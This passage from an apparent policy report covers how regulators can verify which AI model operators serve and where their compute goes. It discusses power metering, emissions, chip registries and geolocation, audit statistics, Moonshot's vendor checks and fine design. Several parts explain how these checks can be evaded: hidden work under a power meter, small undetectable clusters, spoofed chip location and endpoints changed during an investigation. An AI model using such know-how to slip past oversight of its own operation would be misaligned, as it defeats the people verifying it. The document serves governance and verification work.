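and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The meter therefore can't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use the faster 8-bit operations.

This is a theoretical worst case that a real program may not be able to reach. In experiments, the researchers hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity while matching the total energy of an honest run.

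The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, and rule out some unusual idle states. The verifier also has to assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations the researchers measured. The researchers know of no ready-to-use method for reliably observing the clock speed.

In the example of the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours, the meter's usefulness depends on where those hours are. If the operator says that 417 particular chips were idle, the verifier can meter those chips. With h = 0, the formula allows hidden work of up to 26% of each chip's capacity in the worst case, or about 5% if that work resembles the measured language-model calculations. A meter would easily show whether these chips had been serving a model at full speed. But if the unexplained hours are spread across all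 10,000 chips, they amount to about 4% of each chip's time, which is too little to detect even with the strictest limit of 5.9%.

All these figures come from A100s measured one at a time. A meter for a whole data centre would also record cooling and other equipment, which would increase the uncertainty.

### Reading a model's architecture from its emissions

Electromagnetic emissions can reveal more about a model than total power use can. Changing currents in a chip create magnetic fields whose pattern depends on the order and size of the calculations. A neural network runs layer by layer, so the emissions can contain traces of its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

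Gargiulo and Kulp cite several attacks that used physical signals to recover architectures and, in some cases, weights. One of the papers they cite, *Peering Inside the Black-Box* by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, is about recovering a model's architecture from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at long range. It received a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference in 2026.

Like the hidden dimension, the architecture can rule a model out but can't confirm which model is running. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged, so it would still match if an operator replaced an audited model with a version fine-tuned for cyberattacks. A developer may also reuse an architecture for its next model.

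Large language models would probably be harder to read in a working data centre, because each chip holds only part of the model and thousands of neighbouring chips emit signals too. Operators also have good reason to object to such sensors, since a competitor could use the same measurements to copy a secret design.

### Chips the verifier doesn't know about

Meters, taps and registries work only for chips that the verifier can find. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is comparatively easy to watch.

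The simplest way to start a registry is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This needs no new technology, but it requires access to the buildings. Alternatively, chips could prove roughly where they are by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies after t seconds can be at most

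d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another place.

Random inspections are good at detecting when many registered chips are missing. If an operator has moved 417 of its 10,000 registered chips elsewhere, inspectors who check for 100 randomly chosen chips from the registry have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only eight, the chance is about 8%.

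Inspecting registered chips does not reveal unregistered ones. To find those, the verifier has to compare the registry with manufacturers' sales records and trace chips sold before the registry existed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A group of 417 GPUs is about one in every 9,600 shipped that year.

To find chips that appear in no record, the verifier depends largely on people. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes international search warrants, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though no state has ever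 used this power.

All of these methods may miss small installations, such as clusters of fewer than eight high-end chips. Seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 560 gigabytes of memory, and Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion weights take up about 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. An operator could therefore run a model of that size on a cluster that Scher thinks no verifier could reliably find.

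## Turning test results into a regulatory finding

A regulator that wants to fine an operator or withdraw its model has to show that a violation is likely. A single failed test rarely does that, because most operators are honest and even a good test sometimes flags honest ones.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 endpoints, 20 of which serve a substitute model, using a test with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The test flags 18 of the 20 endpoints that serve a substitute and 49 of the other 980, so only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are correct.

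A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Before any test, the odds that an endpoint is dishonest are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A dishonest endpoint is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely to fail as an honest one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 18:

odds after one failure = (1/49) × 18 ≈ 0.37

odds after two failures = (1/49) × 18 × 18 ≈ 6.6

Odds of 6.6 to 1 mean a probability of about 87%. Given the harms assumed earlier, a regulator should request information if the probability is above 5%, but withdraw a model only if the probability is above 91%. One failed test is therefore enough to request information, but even two are not quite enough to withdraw the model.

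The strength of a failed test as evidence depends as much on how common dishonest endpoints are in the market as on the test itself. If 20% of endpoints were dishonest, a single failed test would already correctly indicate dishonesty 82% of the time. The audits described earlier found mismatches at 4 of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter but at 11 of 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, so the same failed test is much stronger evidence against an unofficial reseller than against an endpoint on OpenRouter.

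Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A regulator that tests an honest endpoint once a month has a 46% chance of flagging it at least once in a year. If the regulator decides in advance to act only after three failures in twelve months, the chance of acting against an honest endpoint drops to about 2%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent.

### Two tests that fail for the same reason

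Errors in different tests are often not independent. If they were, two tests that each had a 5% false-alarm rate would both flag an honest endpoint one time in 400. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, the host that adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It would fail both about 78% of the time, because the same prompt affects both.

Suppose that 4% of the honest endpoints in the example (about 39) have an unusual but permitted configuration that always fails both tests. The other honest endpoints fail each test about 1% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. After two failures, about 16 dishonest endpoints and 39 honest ones remain, and the probability of a violation is 29% instead of 87%. A third test of the same kind would lower it to 27%, because it would miss another dishonest endpoint or two and clear almost none of the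 honest ones.

A verifier learns more by using tests that differ in how sensitive they are to honest settings. Five hosts in the same experiments served Gemma-4-31B with 4-bit weights, and some of them also ignored the requested temperature. They failed between 2% and 53% of the audits with long answers but at most 1.3% of those with short answers. When a smaller Gemma model supplied 10% of the answers, the short-answer audits still detected it 89% of the time. An endpoint that fails only the long-answer audits may therefore just have unusual settings.

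### From a query to an inspection

More queries make it less likely that a test result is due to chance, but only information from the operator can rule out an innocent configuration as the cause. A regulator can start with the steps that are least burdensome and disclose the least information, and go further only if the suspicion remains.

| Step | Evidence to keep | How the operator can answer |
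|---|---|---|
| Unannounced queries | The test plan, and every request and answer with its time, settings and billed tokens | Not until it learns of the test, when it can look up the requests in its own logs |
| Repetition from other accounts | The same records for each account, including tests the endpoint passed | By pointing to an outage or update on those dates |
| Request for the serving configuration | The dated written reply, and new scores for the saved answers | By disclosing a system prompt, lower precision or rerouting that the rule permits |
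| Demand for attestation or proof | The raw reports or proofs, and the random numbers the regulator sent | By supplying them, or by showing that its chips or software cannot produce them |
| Inspection | Hashes of the weight files, copies of logs and router settings, and a list of who handled them | By having staff present, keeping duplicates and commissioning its own analysis |

The regulator should finish the first two steps before it contacts the operator, since an operator that knows about the investigation can change the endpoint within hours. Testing from other accounts helps expose an operator that treats some customers differently. It is safest to use each question only once, because the operator may keep a copy. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some evaluators withheld their private prompts from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic retained all prompts and answers for 30 days.

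The configuration request is the most effective way to separate honest hosts from dishonest ones. The regulator can load the stated system prompt and settings into its reference copy and rescore the saved answers without sending new queries. In the example above, if rescoring clears 38 of the 39 unusual honest hosts and none of the 16 dishonest ones, 16 of the remaining 17 cases, or 94%, are real violations. A dishonest operator may invent a configuration that fits the answers, which is one reason to ask for attestation next.

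An attestation report signed in March does not show what the machine was running in February, when the endpoint failed the test. For the earlier period, the regulator needs logs that the operator had already committed to, or records from a cloud company.

Evidence is more convincing if the operator can reproduce it. *API-TAIL* fixed its thresholds before scoring any answers from the endpoints, and scoring the same answers twice gives results that are identical to the last bit. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the chips, software version and launch settings used for each reference copy, and the company dates every result. A regulator could also deposit a hash of its test plan with an independent party before the first query. The operator could then check that the regulator had not run many tests and reported only the failures.

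### Moonshot's checks of companies that host Kimi

The best-documented checks of this kind come from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. Users had complained that Kimi K2 performed worse on some hosts, particularly when calling tools (asking another program to run a search, for example). Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests, records whether the model calls a tool, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

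Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and R the share of the official API's tool calls that the host also made. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Even the official API does not match itself perfectly, because of random sampling. When Moonshot tested its own API several times, Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 76% and never scored below 75.81%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. For the September version of K2, the average was 84% and the pass mark was 80%. In the 15 November 2025 results, two of 11 outside companies fell below the pass mark for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 did for the September version.

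| Model | Host | F1 score | Pass mark | Tool calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Novita | 72.2% | 73% | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.1% | 73% | 83.0% |
| K2, September version | Groq | 69.5% | 80% | 100% |
| K2, September version | Nebius | 50.6% | 80% | 84.5% |

Nebius made 644 tool calls, while the official API made 1,274. If that official run was the basis for the comparison, Nebius's score implies that it made only about 485 (38%) of the same calls. Chutes called tools too often with K2 Thinking, in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official API.

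These large differences do not show that anyone served another model. Novita and Chutes both passed with the September version, so the failures came from particular installations. With the same version, standard open-source serving software also did badly on the format check, where only 76% of tool calls were valid on vLLM and 73% on SGLang. A regulator that treated a low score as proof of substitution would also have accused the engineer in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, who tried to reproduce the official results with vLLM and at first got results they called "broken".

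Moonshot published the scores and advised hosts to update their software, rename certain identifiers and force the output into the right format. When it released Kimi K2.6, it replaced the check with a broader set of tests that begins by checking whether a host enforces the required sampling settings. The full set took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the poor benchmark scores users reported to wrong sampling settings. The company now enforces the required settings in its own API, works with the developers of serving software and gives hosts early access to new models.

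Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so it is not a neutral judge. Its announcement *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also promotes the official API as giving "a major performance boost". Moonshot has published the test program and half of the questions, which lets others check part of its work.

### What marketplaces and hosts did

OpenRouter can act on weaker evidence than a regulator, because it can quickly reverse a decision to send a host less traffic. Under the policy in *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), OpenRouter would test hosts soon after a new model came out, show them the results privately, remove those outside an acceptable range and restore them once they had fixed the problem. Clark did not believe that any host had lowered quality on purpose, but this is not an independent judgment, because OpenRouter depends on these companies for its business.

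In March 2026 OpenRouter automated the process for requests that involve tools. It recalculates each host's speed, tool-call errors and benchmark scores about every five minutes and moves outliers to the back of the queue. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reported that the share of faulty tool calls fell by 88% for GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7, based on only about two days of data. Oliva attributed most errors to the software that interprets tool calls and had seen no measurable effect from quantization alone. OpenRouter stores the statistics behind every decision, so it can later explain why it demoted a host.

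Under the current benchmark rule in OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation, a host drops down the list if its average score over 32 days is more than two standard deviations below a baseline. The baseline is the median score of all hosts in roughly the first three weeks of testing. Each test run goes to one named endpoint, so OpenRouter knows which host produced the score. But because the baseline comes from the hosts themselves, the rule will miss a fault that most of them share.

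The operator of Glama, another marketplace, wrote in the forum discussion *Kimi vendor verifier* that the service had dropped all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment included no measurements, and the decision also affected hosts that Glama did not accuse.

Hosts have sometimes confirmed a problem and fixed it. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each host of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft Azure's was 80.0%. Azure's Lucas Pickup, quoted in Willison (2025), *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, explained that an old version of vLLM had ignored customers' choice of reasoning effort and used the medium level for everyone. After Azure updated its servers, its median rose to 93.3%. Groq's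 rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, while Amazon's fell from 83.3% to 80.0%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned such comparisons into a regular index in August 2026, using its own copy of each model as the reference. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the strictest limits on answer length scored half the reference score or less on difficult science questions. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* put Amazon at 104% of the reference in its autumn results, Azure at 97%, Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. All these cases led to bad publicity or lost traffic, but none established that a host had deliberately substituted a model.

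### Making substitution unprofitable

A fine deters substitution only if the test can tell dishonest operators from honest ones. Let s be what an operator saves each month by substituting, a the chance of an audit that month, π the test's power, α its false-alarm rate and F the fine for a failed test. A dishonest operator expects to pay aπF and an honest one aαF, so cheating stops paying when

F > s / [a(π − α)]

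Suppose an operator can save $100,000 a month by cheating and faces a 10% chance of an audit each month. If the test has a power of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the fine has to exceed about $1.6 million to deter cheating. If the power is only 9%, as it was for *API-TAIL* when an old Qwen release supplied 5% of short answers, the fine has to exceed $25 million. False alarms would then cost an honest operator an average of $125,000 a month, more than the savings from cheating. A regulator that checks the configuration before fining anyone lowers the false-alarm rate and can deter cheating with a smaller fine.

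*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) finds the same problem in networks whose members lose a deposit if they are caught cheating. As a substitute becomes harder to recognize, the required deposit grows without limit, and the network has to rely more on members' reputations.

Larger fines can also tempt a regulator to audit less. In the standard inspection game, an audit costs the inspector k, catching a violation is worth b, and audits make no mistakes. In equilibrium, the audit rate and the violation rate are

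audit rate = s / F, violation rate = k / b

Doubling the fine halves the number of audits and leaves the number of violations unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspections, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A regulator can avoid the paradox by committing to a fixed number of audits. Cheaper tests also help, because they lower k.

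Customers can also set hosts against each other. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, consider a customer with a long series of requests and several hosts that may secretly use cheaper models or inflate the bill. The customer announces a procedure in advance:

1. Send a batch of requests to every host and measure the value of the answers minus their price.
2. Give most of the remaining requests to the best host, as long as its average value stays close to that of the second-best host or above it.
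3. Send each host some final requests without checking the answers, as a reward for its earlier behaviour.

If the best host's honest service is worth $10 per thousand requests and the second-best host's is worth $7, the best host can lower its quality until its service is also worth $7. Cao and colleagues prove that if a procedure gives hosts a strategy that is near-optimal whatever their rivals do, it cannot guarantee the customer a fixed share of the $3 difference. In a simulation with a million requests, the customer got about three quarters of the value that the best host would have provided with honest service throughout.

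This limits a customer's losses but does not help a regulator who needs the audited model to be the one in service. Hosts can still substitute another model, and the procedure pays them for unchecked answers at the end. It also assumes that customers can put a value on every answer and that hosts don't collude, although the best two hosts would have good reason to.

### Staff disclosures and documents

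Queries cannot reveal a model that the public can't access, and they rarely explain why an endpoint failed. The benchmark showed that something was wrong at Azure, but it took an employee to identify the cause, an ignored setting. Outsiders also could not be certain that Anthropic had misrouted requests, or which base model Cursor had used for Composer 2, until the companies confirmed it.

A regulator can assess a whistleblower's report with the same arithmetic it uses for a test result. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that an operator runs an undeclared model, and an engineer then reports one. If such a report is 50 times as likely when the model exists as when it doesn't, the probability rises to about 51%. That justifies demanding documents but not imposing a fine, since the engineer may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

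The most useful documents are those the operator created for its own purposes before the investigation began. Router settings show which model received which requests, access logs show who used each model and when, and internal bills show how many chip-hours it consumed. All of these are easier to request if an engineer can name the model's internal identifier. The regulator can also compare the bills with the chip-hours the operator declared.

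Witnesses can share a source of error just as tests can. Two engineers who heard about a hidden model from the same colleague add little to each other's accounts. An access log and a cloud company's invoice that agree on the dates are much stronger evidence, because different organizations produced them for different reasons.
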